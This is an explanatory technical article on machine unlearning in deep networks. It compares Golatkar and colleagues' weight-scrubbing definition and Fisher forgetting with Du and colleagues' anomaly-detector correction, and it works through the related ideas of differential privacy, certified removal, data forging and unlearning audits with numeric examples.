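# Selective forgetting in deep networks: "Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net" and lifelong-learning approaches

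## Two meanings of forgetting in a trained network

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The term originally referred to removing the influence of particular training examples, such as photographs of a person who has withdrawn consent. Researchers also use "unlearning" and "forgetting" for other changes in a trained network, and two papers from November 2019 show how much these meanings can differ.

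*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019; presented at CVPR 2020) opens with a joke about MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The digit 6 wants its identity scrubbed from digit-recognition systems. The digit 9 has already made a similar demand, and the systems now return nine scores instead of ten, so every picture of a 9 gets a random answer between 0 and 8. But the network may still hold information about 9s and merely suppress it in the output. Golatkar and his colleagues aim to change the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that nobody who inspects them can tell them from the weights of a network trained without the examples in question.

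Du, Chen and colleagues presented the other paper, *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning*, at CCS, a computer security conference held in London that November. It addresses a weakness of anomaly detectors that train only on normal events, such as the entries of a server log, and raise an alarm when a new event looks improbable. Sometimes such a detector classifies an abnormal event as normal, which is a false negative. An administrator may notice and report the error, but a network that models only normal events has no obvious way to use the correction. The paper aims to provide one by lowering the probability that the network gives to the reported event without changing how it classifies other events.

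Golatkar and colleagues want to erase the information that certain training examples left in the weights, while Du and colleagues want to reverse a model's classification of an event that may never have been in the training data.

### How training data end up in the weights

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Given an image of a digit it returns ten scores, one per digit, and training is the search for weights that make the scores come out right on a set of examples. A loss function turns "right" into a number, low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability and higher as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training steps the other way:

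w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 5, the slope is 4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight's next value is 4.6.

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small random batch of examples instead of all of them. A random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches. Training on the same data with another seed gives slightly different weights, so a training set corresponds to a distribution of possible networks. The same is true of the training set with one example removed.

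Deleting an example from the database doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Suppose a model has one weight, is trained on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and has as its loss the sum of the squared distances from the weight to each number. Training ends at the average, 5. If the 9 is then deleted, the weight is still 5, and anyone who knows the other two numbers can work out the 9 from it. Training on 2 and 4 alone would have ended at 3. Here the 9 is the forget set, the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and the 2 and the 4 are the retain set, all the other training examples. The model at 3 is the retrained model, which is trained from the start on the retain set alone and serves as the standard for forgetting.

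Weights don't hold data as separate items, so a system that keeps its data outside them is easier to clean in one respect. *Authority Before Utility* (2026), which deals with the external memory stores of language models, notes that an operator can withhold a stored item without retraining, though copies may survive in summaries and replicas.

Training examples vary greatly in how much they affect the trained network. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use a memorization score that Feldman proposed in 2020, which is the probability, over random seeds, that a model trained with the example gives it its training label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. Their example is a picture of a cat labeled "chair". If 90 of 100 networks trained with the picture label it "chair", and none of 100 trained without it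 do, the score is 0.9. An ordinary, correctly labeled cat picture, one among thousands, scores close to zero because a network can learn to label it correctly from the others.

### Curvature, sensitivity and divergence

Three quantities recur in this literature. The first is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes the loss's curvature, or how quickly its slope changes. Take two weights, a and b, and the loss 50a² + 0.5b². The minimum is at zero for both weights, and the Hessian's diagonal entries are 100 for a and 1 for b. Moving a by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5, while moving b by the same amount raises it by only 0.005. Disturbing b therefore harms the model much less than disturbing a.

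For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and Golatkar and colleagues judge it too computationally demanding for deep networks. They instead use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on each weight and needs only first derivatives. To calculate it for a weight, one takes the derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages over the inputs and over the possible answers, weighting each answer by the probability the model gives it.

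For example, a model with one weight w might set the probability p of "yes" through the logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher information is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Adding 0.1 to w raises p from 0.500 to 0.525 in the first case, but only from 0.990 to 0.991 in the second. The Fisher information equals the second derivative of the loss exactly in this simple model, but only approximates it in a deep network.

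The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q. It is the average, under p, of log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two are equal. If p is a fair coin and q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. Swapping the coins gives about 0.37 nats, so the order matters. Golatkar and colleagues compare the distribution over weights from training on everything and then cleaning up with the distribution from training on only the retain set.

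### The 2015 origin

Both papers cite *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), in which Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, gave the problem its name. They start from what they call the lineage of data, meaning everything a system derives from a record, including statistics, features and models. A member of their lab lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!". The owner kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

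Cao and Yang also list more serious cases. Earlier research had recovered patients' genetic markers from a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. An attacker can also add crafted data to an anomaly detector's training set to stop it from detecting anomalies, and the detector must then forget that data to be secure again. *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning* has a similar security motive, but Cao and Yang are concerned with data that the detector did train on.

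They judge forgetting by two measures, timeliness and completeness. Timeliness is the speed-up over retraining. Completeness is how closely the unlearned system agrees with the retrained one, measured as the share of test inputs on which both give the same prediction. A wrong prediction doesn't count against completeness if the retrained system makes the same mistake. They also recognized the difficulty with random seeds, so they accept an unlearned system as complete if it matches any system that retraining could have produced.

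Their method trains the model on sums computed from the data, not on the data directly. Suppose 100 training scripts are labeled "malicious" and 40 of them contain a certain feature. A naive Bayes classifier estimates the probability of the feature in a malicious script as 40/100. Forgetting one malicious script that has the feature means subtracting one from both counts, which gives 39/99, exactly the figure retraining would give. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took about a second, while retraining took a day and two hours.

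Gradient descent is harder because each step starts where the last one ended, so removing one example changes one step and every step after it. Cao and Yang propose to resume training from the old end point on the remaining data. They consider the result complete if the algorithm has only one possible end point, or if retraining could have started from the old one. Neither condition helps much with a deep network, because training can end at many different points and the trained weights are unlikely to occur as a random start. Golatkar and colleagues say that this method and its early successors do not apply to deep networks, while Du and colleagues think it could perhaps be extended to them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning*, agree with Golatkar and colleagues about large models with complex structure.

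### Removal, loss and correction

At least three things go by the name of forgetting or unlearning, and most of the confusion comes from running them together.

In Cao and Yang's sense, forgetting is removal on request. The standard is a model retrained without the removed data, so a network that has forgotten an example may still classify it correctly. If a hundred cat pictures are removed from a set of thousands, the retrained network will still recognise most of them. Triantafillou and colleagues say that only the additional knowledge gained from training on the forget set has to be removed. They would call this goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample.

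Catastrophic forgetting, by contrast, is the unintended loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning*, credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) with the first formal account. The usual measure compares a network's performance on a task just after learning it with its performance on that task at the end of all training. It shows how much skill the network has lost, but not whether individual examples can still be traced.

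Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, tested that second question directly. They trained an image classifier, fed it a batch of unusual examples ten times at one point, and then continued with the ordinary data. Throughout, they ran a membership inference attack, which is used to infer whether a given example was in the training set. The attack's precision stayed very high for many epochs (passes through the data) and took ten epochs to fall to roughly 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Traces of individual examples do fade in practice, but this is not guaranteed, because they also found settings, including training without any randomness, in which the traces do not fade at all. They note that unlearning is a stricter requirement, since every possible attack has to fail.

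The remaining sense of forgetting is correcting a verdict, for which the retrained model is not a useful standard. Du and colleagues give the example of a detector trained on two log sequences. In each, a user logs in, runs either a program or a game, and exits, after which the processor load goes up. The detector may generalise from these that any activity in the middle is normal. It then accepts a sequence with a text editor in the middle and the same high load, although a text editor shouldn't cause that load and a hidden attack might. The suspicious sequence was never in the training set, so there is no example to delete, and retraining "without it" would use the same data and, apart from the effect of random seeds, give the same wrong answer. Even the broader "unlearning" of Triantafillou and colleagues, which removes every training example of a behaviour, would change nothing if the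 training set contains no example of it. The detector needs new information that this event is abnormal, which Du and colleagues supply by raising the loss on the event.

Deliberate forgetting can mean removal or correction, and each of the 2019 papers addresses one of these. Both also have to deal with accidental forgetting, because changing the weights for one example can make the network worse at handling all the others.

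### Near lifelong learning, but not the same

In lifelong learning, often called continual learning, a network keeps training after the first round, learning from new tasks or data as they arrive while keeping what it learned before. In the version Du and colleagues study, events arrive as a stream, an expert reports the detector's mistakes, and those mistakes are used to make small updates. These updates risk catastrophic forgetting, which the researchers treat as one of the main problems to solve.

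Golatkar and colleagues also place their work in lifelong learning because they consider any change to a learned model that is meant to achieve or avoid forgetting to be part of that field. Their method is also technically related to elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method from 2017 that uses the Fisher information to find the weights an old task depends on, then holds those weights nearly still while the network learns something new. Golatkar and colleagues compute the Fisher information on the retain set and use it the other way round, to find where they can add noise that destroys information about the forget set with little effect on everything else. Du and colleagues use a similar idea for its original purpose of protecting what the network has learned. More recent work, such as *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), tries to combine continual learning and machine unlearning in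 one network.

A network's accuracy on a task can collapse while information about the task's data remains accessible in its weights, so catastrophic forgetting is not a way to delete data. Golatkar and colleagues assume an attacker who can read those weights as well as query the network, and a drop in accuracy is very weak evidence that such an attacker cannot recover the information.

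## What it means to behave as if data were never seen

Besides classifying images, someone who has a network's weights can measure its confidence on a particular photograph, inspect a single filter in an early layer, or train the network further and time how quickly it learns a set of images. Golatkar and colleagues call anything an observer computes from the weights a readout function, f(w). Their definition of forgetting compares the readouts of a model trained on all the data and then scrubbed with those of a model trained only on the retain set. Scrubbing is a change to the weights meant to remove information about the forget set.

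Let D be the whole training set, D_f the forget set and D_r the retain set. Let w be the weights that training produces and S the scrubbing function, which takes those weights and may also use D_f. By Definition 1, S is optimal for the readout f if there is another function S₀, which does not depend on D_f, such that

KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

The first distribution comes from training on D, scrubbing, and reading out, and the second from training on D_r, applying S₀, and reading out. If the two are equal, an observer who has the readout can do no better than chance at guessing which procedure produced the model.

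### Why S₀ is there

Scrubbing often adds noise that a retrained model doesn't have, so the two can differ if S₀ leaves the retrained weights unchanged. In the one-weight model from the previous section, training on 2, 4 and 9 ended at 5, and training on 2 and 4 ended at 3. Suppose the scrubbing function subtracts 2 and adds a little random noise. The scrubbed weight lands near 3 while the retrained weight is exactly 3, so an observer can tell them apart, although the noise carries no information about the 9. If S₀ adds the same kind of noise to the retrained weight, this difference disappears. Golatkar and colleagues describe S₀ as a certificate of forgetting because it gives a way to produce the same readouts from a model that never had the forget set.

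The certificate is worthless if S₀ can use the forget set. In that case S could do nothing, and S₀could discard the retrained weights and train a new model on all of D. The divergence between the two sides would be zero, but the 9 would still be in the model.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Scrubbing a deep network rarely brings the divergence to exactly zero, so it matters what a small positive value means. Proposition 1 answers this by treating the forget set as a random draw. Let Y be any attribute of it, for instance whether it includes a photograph of a certain woman. The mutual information I(Y; f(S(w))) is the number of nats that the readout reveals about Y on average, and the proposition bounds it:

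I(Y; f(S(w))) ≤ E[ KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ]

with the average E taken over possible forget sets. The proof has two steps. Y can affect the readout only by way of the forget set, and processing data cannot create information, so the readout reveals no more about Y than about the forget set as a whole. That second amount is the average divergence between the readouts for one forget set and the readouts pooled over all forget sets. Replacing the pooled distribution with any other fixed distribution can only make the average divergence larger. The readouts from S₀ and the retain set are such a distribution, but only if they are the same for every forget set, which is the mathematical reason why S₀ may not depend on D_f.

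A yes-or-no attribute with even odds carries ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. If the average divergence is 0.02 nats, the attacker can learn at most 0.02 of those 0.69 nats. This bound is an average over forget sets, so a very unusual example could still leak more than a typical one.

Lemma 1 shows that, for every readout f, the divergence between the readouts is at most the divergence between the weights. Suppose scrubbing produces three possible weight settings with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reference procedure produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The divergence between the weights is about 0.10 nats. A readout that gives the same value for the first two settings has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases, so its divergence is zero. Merging settings never increases the divergence. Matching the weight distributions therefore protects against every readout,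 whichever one an attacker chooses.

### Forgetting everything, and the price of a nat

The definition alone is very easy to satisfy. S and S₀ can both set every weight to the same constant, which leaves no information about the forget set or anything else. Unlimited noise works just as well. Suppose that in the one-weight model the scrubbing function leaves the 5 where it is and only adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, while S₀ adds the same noise to the retrained 3. The divergence is 2/σ². The attacker in this table gets one noisy weight and has to guess which procedure it came from:

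| Noise σ | Divergence (nats) | Attacker guesses right | Average loss on 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 18 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 54% | 210 |

The retrained model has a loss of 2, so the noise that almost hides the 9 also ruins the model.

Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum that they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

E[ L_Dr(S(w)) ] + λ · KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) )

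The first term is the scrubbed model's average loss on the retain set, and each remaining nat of divergence adds λ to the sum. In the example the sum is 10 + 2σ² + 2λ/σ², which is smallest when σ is the fourth root of λ. Setting λ to 1 gives σ = 1, and setting it to 16 gives σ = 2. Shifting the weight from 5 to 3 without adding noise would be better still, since it reduces the loss to 2 and the divergence to zero. In a deep network nobody knows the right shift exactly, so noise is needed to mask the error in the shift.

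### Comparing runs with the same seed

The second term of the Lagrangian is very hard to compute for a deep network, because it compares two distributions over perhaps millions of weights and each training run gives a single sample. The local forgetting bound gets around this by comparing runs in pairs. Write s for the random seed. Then

KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) ) ≤ E_s[ KL( P(S(w) | D, s) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r, s) ) ]

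With the seed fixed, training is deterministic and the only randomness left is the noise from scrubbing. If that noise is Gaussian with covariance Σ on both sides, the right-hand side becomes

½ · E_s[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ]

where h(w) is the original model's weights after any deliberate shift and w′ is the weights of the model retrained with the same seed. In the one-weight example this is (5 − 3)²/2σ², the 2/σ² behind the table. The formula also shows that there are two ways to forget: bring the two sets of weights closer together, or add noise in the directions where they differ.

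The bound is useful only if runs with the same seed end close together. Golatkar and colleagues assume that the forget set is a small part of the data and that training is stable, meaning that adding or removing a few examples changes the result only slightly. They also start from a pre-trained network, which gives the two runs less time to diverge, but the bound then cannot cover anything the network learned in pre-training.

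The bound can greatly overestimate the divergence. Suppose that training on D gives a weight of 3 with one seed and 5 with another, and that training on D_r gives the same two weights with the seeds swapped. The two distributions are identical, so the true divergence is zero, but the weights for each seed differ by 2, and with σ = 1 the bound is 2 nats. Evaluating the bound also requires w′, the retrained model. Researchers can use it to test a method, but an operator who computes it for a particular request has already done the retraining that scrubbing was meant to avoid.

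### Differential privacy and certified removal

Differential privacy is an older and stricter condition that applies to the training algorithm A itself. It requires that, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for every set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(A(D) ∈ T) / P(A(D′) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

Here ε is the privacy parameter. At ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% more likely with an example than without it. At ε = 1, it can be up to about 2.7 times as likely. A model trained this way with a small ε hardly needs scrubbing, because no single example had much influence on it. But the condition protects every example in case any one of them later needs to be forgotten, and this usually reduces accuracy a lot.

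Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, ask for less. Their removal mechanism M takes the trained model, the dataset and the example x, and for every T, D and x in D it has to satisfy

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

where D∖x is the dataset without x. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, requires P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ, and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. Roughly, δ is the probability that the ε guarantee fails.

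Every differentially private algorithm satisfies certified removal with a removal mechanism M that does nothing, but an algorithm can satisfy certified removal without being differentially private. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training examples, so it can delete one perfectly, with ε = 0, but it isn't differentially private. The difference can affect accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, Guo and colleagues got 22.7% accuracy from a fully private network and 71.2% from a private feature extractor topped with a linear classifier that supports certified removal.

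Guo and colleagues also show why it isn't enough for the weights to be *nearly* right. Take a linear model in which each training example is the only one that uses a particular weight. If the example was never in the training data, that weight is exactly zero. A removal method that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the example was there. To hide such residues, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during training. They don't need an S₀ because the retrained model has the same randomness built in. Golatkar and colleagues want to scrub networks already trained in the ordinary way, so they add noise after training and must add it separately to the reference model.

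Golatkar and colleagues call their condition a generalised and weaker form of differential privacy. It is weaker partly because it concerns only the chosen forget set, and partly because the KL divergence is an average while ε limits the worst case. Suppose a set of weights comes up once in a million runs after scrubbing and once in a trillion after retraining. This case adds only about 0.00001 nats to the divergence, but an attacker who finds those weights can be almost certain that the model was once trained on the forget set. Certified removal with δ = 0 would require an ε of at least 13.8 here.

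A standard conversion turns some average-type measures into certificates. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a bound of ε on the Rényi divergence of order α gives an (ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ) guarantee. This conversion does not work for the KL divergence, which is the limit of the Rényi divergence as α approaches 1, because the added term grows without limit as α approaches 1.

Guo and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, but for a narrower range of models. Their proofs cover linear models with convex losses, and they list non-convex losses, which deep networks have, as unsupported. A few later methods certify non-convex models, and the definition has moved closer to Golatkar's. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a definition that compares the unlearned model with the output of a reference algorithm, which uses only the retain set and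 must be the same for every forget set. This reference algorithm has much the same role as S₀. The paper also gives a stricter version for an attacker who knows the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes the comparison between matched runs part of the definition.

### Three hard cases

Removing the score for the digit 9 from an MNIST classifier might come close to passing as forgetting if the readout consists only of the nine remaining scores, but it fails for readouts of the weights. Golatkar and colleagues trained two networks with the same seed, one with 5s and one without. Some filters had specialised in 5s and differed between the two networks, while others were identical. Deleting an output leaves such specialised filters in place. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, similarly holds that changing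 a model's outputs can be useful but is unlearning only if the result is close to the model retrained without a specified forget set.

Definition 1 doesn't count a guess about the forgotten data as a leak if a model trained only on the remaining data supports the same guess. For example, if the training set consists of faces, anyone can guess that the forgotten faces had two eyes without looking at the model. This seems right for eyes, but it is less comfortable when a person wants to be forgotten. If a man asks an operator to forget one photograph of him and nine others stay in the training set, the retrained model will probably still recognise him, and so may a perfectly scrubbed one. For him to be forgotten as a person, all ten photographs have to be in the forget set.

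A network may have to forget some images of a class while still recognising the class. Golatkar and colleagues retrained networks without 100 images of one class. The retrained networks misclassified 15.3% of the missing images in a dataset of ten celebrities' faces, and 19.3% in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The original networks had misclassified none of them. A scrubbed network should therefore misclassify about 15% of the missing faces or 19% of the missing CIFAR-10 images, not all or none of them. Misclassifying all 100 may even draw attention to the forgotten images, since no ordinary network would fail on exactly those pictures. If a whole class is removed, however, the retrained network gets 100% of its images wrong, because it has never seen the label.

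### Is matching the weights too much to ask?

Many different weight settings make a network behave in the same way. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the weights without changing any output. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, raise this as a problem with their earlier approach. The forget set may affect which of the equivalent settings training reaches, and a bound on the information remaining in the weights has to include that effect even if it changes no prediction.

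They choose a narrower readout, the network's outputs on a limited number of queries. Those outputs never contain more information than the weights, and in their experiments the bound on what an attacker could learn from queries alone was orders of magnitude smaller at the same accuracy. Similar outputs don't protect the data completely, because an attacker can craft queries that reveal unusually much. The weaker standard also doesn't help once an operator publishes the weights. How much has to match therefore depends on what the attacker can access, and Definition 1 allows for this through the choice of f.

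Matching behaviour is also difficult. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) require only that an unlearned model's predictions be close to the retrained model's. They consider methods that use only gradients on the forget set, applied to models that train in stages, as language models do. For linear models, they prove that two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders diverge exponentially fast when both undergo gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set. After enough steps, at most one can be close to the retrained model. They found the same divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, where the drop in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by over 20% with the order of the stages. The result doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, such as scrubbing with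 the retain set's Fisher information.

### Is the retrained model the right target?

Definition 1 covers an attacker who has the scrubbed model, but not one who also kept a copy of the original. Even perfect retraining doesn't protect against the second attacker. In the one-weight example, someone who knows that the average of three numbers was 5 and that the average of the remaining two is 3 can calculate that the missing number is 15 − 6 = 9.

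Matching perfect retraining can also expose people who never requested deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls very few data points can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by requesting deletions, if the system responds to each request as perfect retraining would. They propose an alternative definition that protects the remaining data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) goes further and calls the retrained model an ill-posed standard in crucial respects. These are good reasons not to treat Definition 1 as a complete account of privacy, but they don't affect its narrower use as a test of whether a model still depends on the forget set.

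### Can anyone check?

The best-known objection, from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), is that different data can produce the same weights. In the one-weight model, a training step on the number 9 moves the weight exactly as far as a step on a batch of 5 and 13, because the average gradient is the same. If the training set also contains a 5 and a 13, an operator can rewrite the training log so that this batch replaces the 9 wherever it appears. Every step in the new log can still be verified and the final weights are the same, so the operator can claim to have forgotten the 9 without changing the model.

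Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that it becomes easier as batches grow, because the averages of large batches from the same source are similar. They also tested it on a small network trained on MNIST digits. To replace a batch that contained the unwanted image, they drew many random batches without it and kept the one that gave the most similar step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, not for weights, and that this invalidates all existing approximate methods, including scrubbing.

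The first half of that conclusion is right, but the second is too strong. Definition 1 compares the distributions that two procedures produce, with the training algorithm held fixed. It isn't a test of whether a particular set of weights is clean. Thudi and colleagues reply that an operator could choose batches so that the distributions match as well. But an operator who picks batches to imitate the 9 has to know the 9, and Definition 1 rules this out just as it rules out an S₀ that uses the forget set. Forging does show that an outsider who has only the weights, or even the weights and a log, may be unable to tell an honest operator from a dishonest one.

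Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much a training step varies when repeated on different hardware. Existing forging methods often left errors several orders of magnitude larger than this variation, so a careful verifier would notice them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable substitutes are extremely rare. As the permitted error shrinks, the volume of substitute data points shrinks at least as fast as the error raised to the power (d − r)/2, where d is the number of values in a data point and r is 2 for linear regression. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, that power would be 391. The proof doesn't rule out substitutes, however, and both results depend on the verifier having access to a training log.

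The remaining option is to check the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data, and it defends against two known forging attacks. Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the algorithm instead of the operator. In each run, their auditor trains a model on a random half of some candidate batches, has the algorithm unlearn that half, and then tries to identify those batches from the resulting model. Guesses that are reliably better than chance put a lower limit on ε. The limits were very small for algorithms with proven guarantees. For methods without them, including a Hessian-based one, they often exceeded 50 to 60, and an ε of 50 allows one outcome to be more than 10²¹ times as likely as it should be. Such an audit can refute a claim of forgetting, but a low limit doesn't prove the claim,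 because a better attack might succeed.

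## How scrubbing shifts the weights and adds noise

Golatkar and colleagues derive a shift that moves the weights towards the retrained weights. The shift is exact for an idealised kind of training, and they add noise to mask its errors in real training. For deep networks, they omit the shift and only add noise.

### Rewinding and replaying training

The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic, a bowl with the same curvature everywhere, both on all the data and on the retain set. It also assumes that training is a gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let a be the weights that minimise the loss on all the data and A the Hessian of that loss, and let b and B be the same for the retain set. Up to constants,

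L_D(w) = ½ (w − a)ᵀ A (w − a) and L_r(w) = ½ (w − b)ᵀ B (w − b)

If training starts at w₀ and runs for a time t on all the data, it ends at

w = a + e^(−At) (w₀ − a)

With a single weight, e^(−At) is an ordinary exponential, and the distance to the minimum shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time. When there are many weights, e^(−At) is a matrix that shrinks the distance at a different rate in each direction.

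Nothing random happens after the start, so the equation also runs backwards. From the trained weights w, the starting point was w₀ = a + e^(At)(w − a). Training from that point on the retain set, for the same time, would have ended at b + e^(−Bt)(w₀ − b). Putting the first expression into the second, and writing d for w − a and d_r for w − b, gives the shift:

h(w) = w + e^(−Bt) e^(At) d + e^(−Bt) (d_r − d) − d_r

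By Proposition 3, h turns the weights from training on all the data into the weights from training on the retain set, for every seed and every t, so the divergence is zero without any noise. Computing h doesn't require knowing the two minima in advance, because d = A⁻¹∇L_D(w) and d_r = B⁻¹∇L_r(w) depend only on gradients and Hessians at the trained weights.

The main text of the paper prints the third term with its sign reversed, as e^(−Bt)(d − d_r), both in Proposition 3 and in the later version with noise. The proof in the appendix has the correct factor, d_r − d. At t = 0 no training has taken place, so h should leave the weights unchanged, and with d_r − d the added terms cancel, leaving h(w) = w. The sign in the main text instead gives h(w) = w + 2(d − d_r), which moves an untrained model by twice the distance between the two minima.

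### Forgetting one number out of four

Suppose a model with one weight estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is half the sum of the squared distances from the weight to those numbers. The minimum is at 4. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so A is 4. Without the 10, the minimum is at 2 and B is 3.

If training converges, the starting point stops mattering. Both exponential terms in h vanish, which leaves

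S(w) = w − B⁻¹ ∇L_r(w)

This is a Newton step, which moves directly to the minimum of a quadratic loss. At w = 4, the gradient on the retained numbers is (4 − 1) + (4 − 2) + (4 − 3) = 6. Dividing by the curvature, 3, gives a step of 2, so w becomes 4 − 2 = 2, exactly the value that retraining gives.

If training stops early, the Newton step goes too far. Starting from 0 and stopping at t = 0.5, training on all four numbers reaches 3.46 and training on three reaches 1.55. A Newton step from 3.46 still lands on 2. The time-dependent formula gives the correct 1.55, or 0.66 with the misprinted sign. Golatkar and colleagues had the same problem with a small logistic regression stopped after 10 epochs, and found the time-dependent formula essential there.

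However, that version multiplies any error in w by e^((A−B)t), which is e^t in this example, so at t = 10 an error of 0.001 becomes 22. Real training always deviates somewhat from a gradient flow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, one training step covers 40% of the distance to the minimum, while the flow covers 33% in the same time. To limit the growth of such errors, the researchers replace e^(−Bt)e^(At) with the exponential of (A − B)t and cap the eigenvalues of A − B, its curvatures along its main directions, at 1/t. No error can then grow by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. Merging the two exponentials is exact only if A and B give the same product in either order, but the researchers found it a good approximation in practice.

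### How much noise, and where

Proposition 4 deals with the error that remains after the shift. Suppose h(w) misses the retrained weights by a random amount with covariance Σ_h, and the operator adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The noise raises the average loss on the retain set by ½ tr(BΣ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The information bound that remains is ½ tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h) nats. The Forgetting Lagrangian, which weighs loss against remaining information, becomes

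L_r(h(w)) + ½ tr(BΣ) + (λ/2) tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h)

More noise increases the middle term and reduces the last one. Setting the derivative with respect to Σ to zero gives the best compromise:

Σ B Σ = λ Σ_h

If the error has the same variance σ_h² in every direction, the solution is Σ = (λσ_h²)^(1/2) B^(−1/2). Noise with this covariance is drawn by multiplying standard normal noise by the square root of Σ, which is (λσ_h²)^(1/4) B^(−1/4). The published procedure raises λσ_h² to the power 1/2 instead of 1/4, but this changes only the overall scale of the noise, which the operator tunes anyway.

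The table applies the rule to two independent weights, with λ = 1 and a typical error σ_h of 0.1 in each.

| Curvature | Noise (standard deviation) | Added loss | Remaining information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 nats |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 nats |

The flat direction gets about three times as much noise because noise does little harm there. Equal noise on both weights, at the same total loss of 0.55, would leave about 0.92 nats instead of 0.55. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a method that does use equal noise. It takes a Newton step on the retain set's loss, then adds Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. Equal noise suits guarantees such as certified removal because it requires only an upper limit on the distance to the retrained weights, not their direction.

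### Fisher forgetting

The Hessian of a deep network is too large to compute, and it may have negative curvature in some directions. If it does, a Newton step moves toward a maximum in those directions, and B^(−1/4) is not a real matrix. Golatkar and colleagues instead use the Fisher information, which is never negative. To reduce its size, they keep only the diagonal, one number per weight, and ignore interactions between weights.

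They found this approximation too poor for a Newton step. It can fail because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and an interaction of 0.9. If both are 1 too high, the gradient for each is 1.9, and the step moves each weight by 1.9 instead of 1. If one is 1 too high and the other 1 too low, the gradients are only 0.1 and −0.1, and the step covers a tenth of the distance. With 100 such weights, all 1 too high, the step would be about 90 times too long.

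Fisher forgetting therefore leaves out the shift:

S(w) = w + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) F^(−1/4) ε

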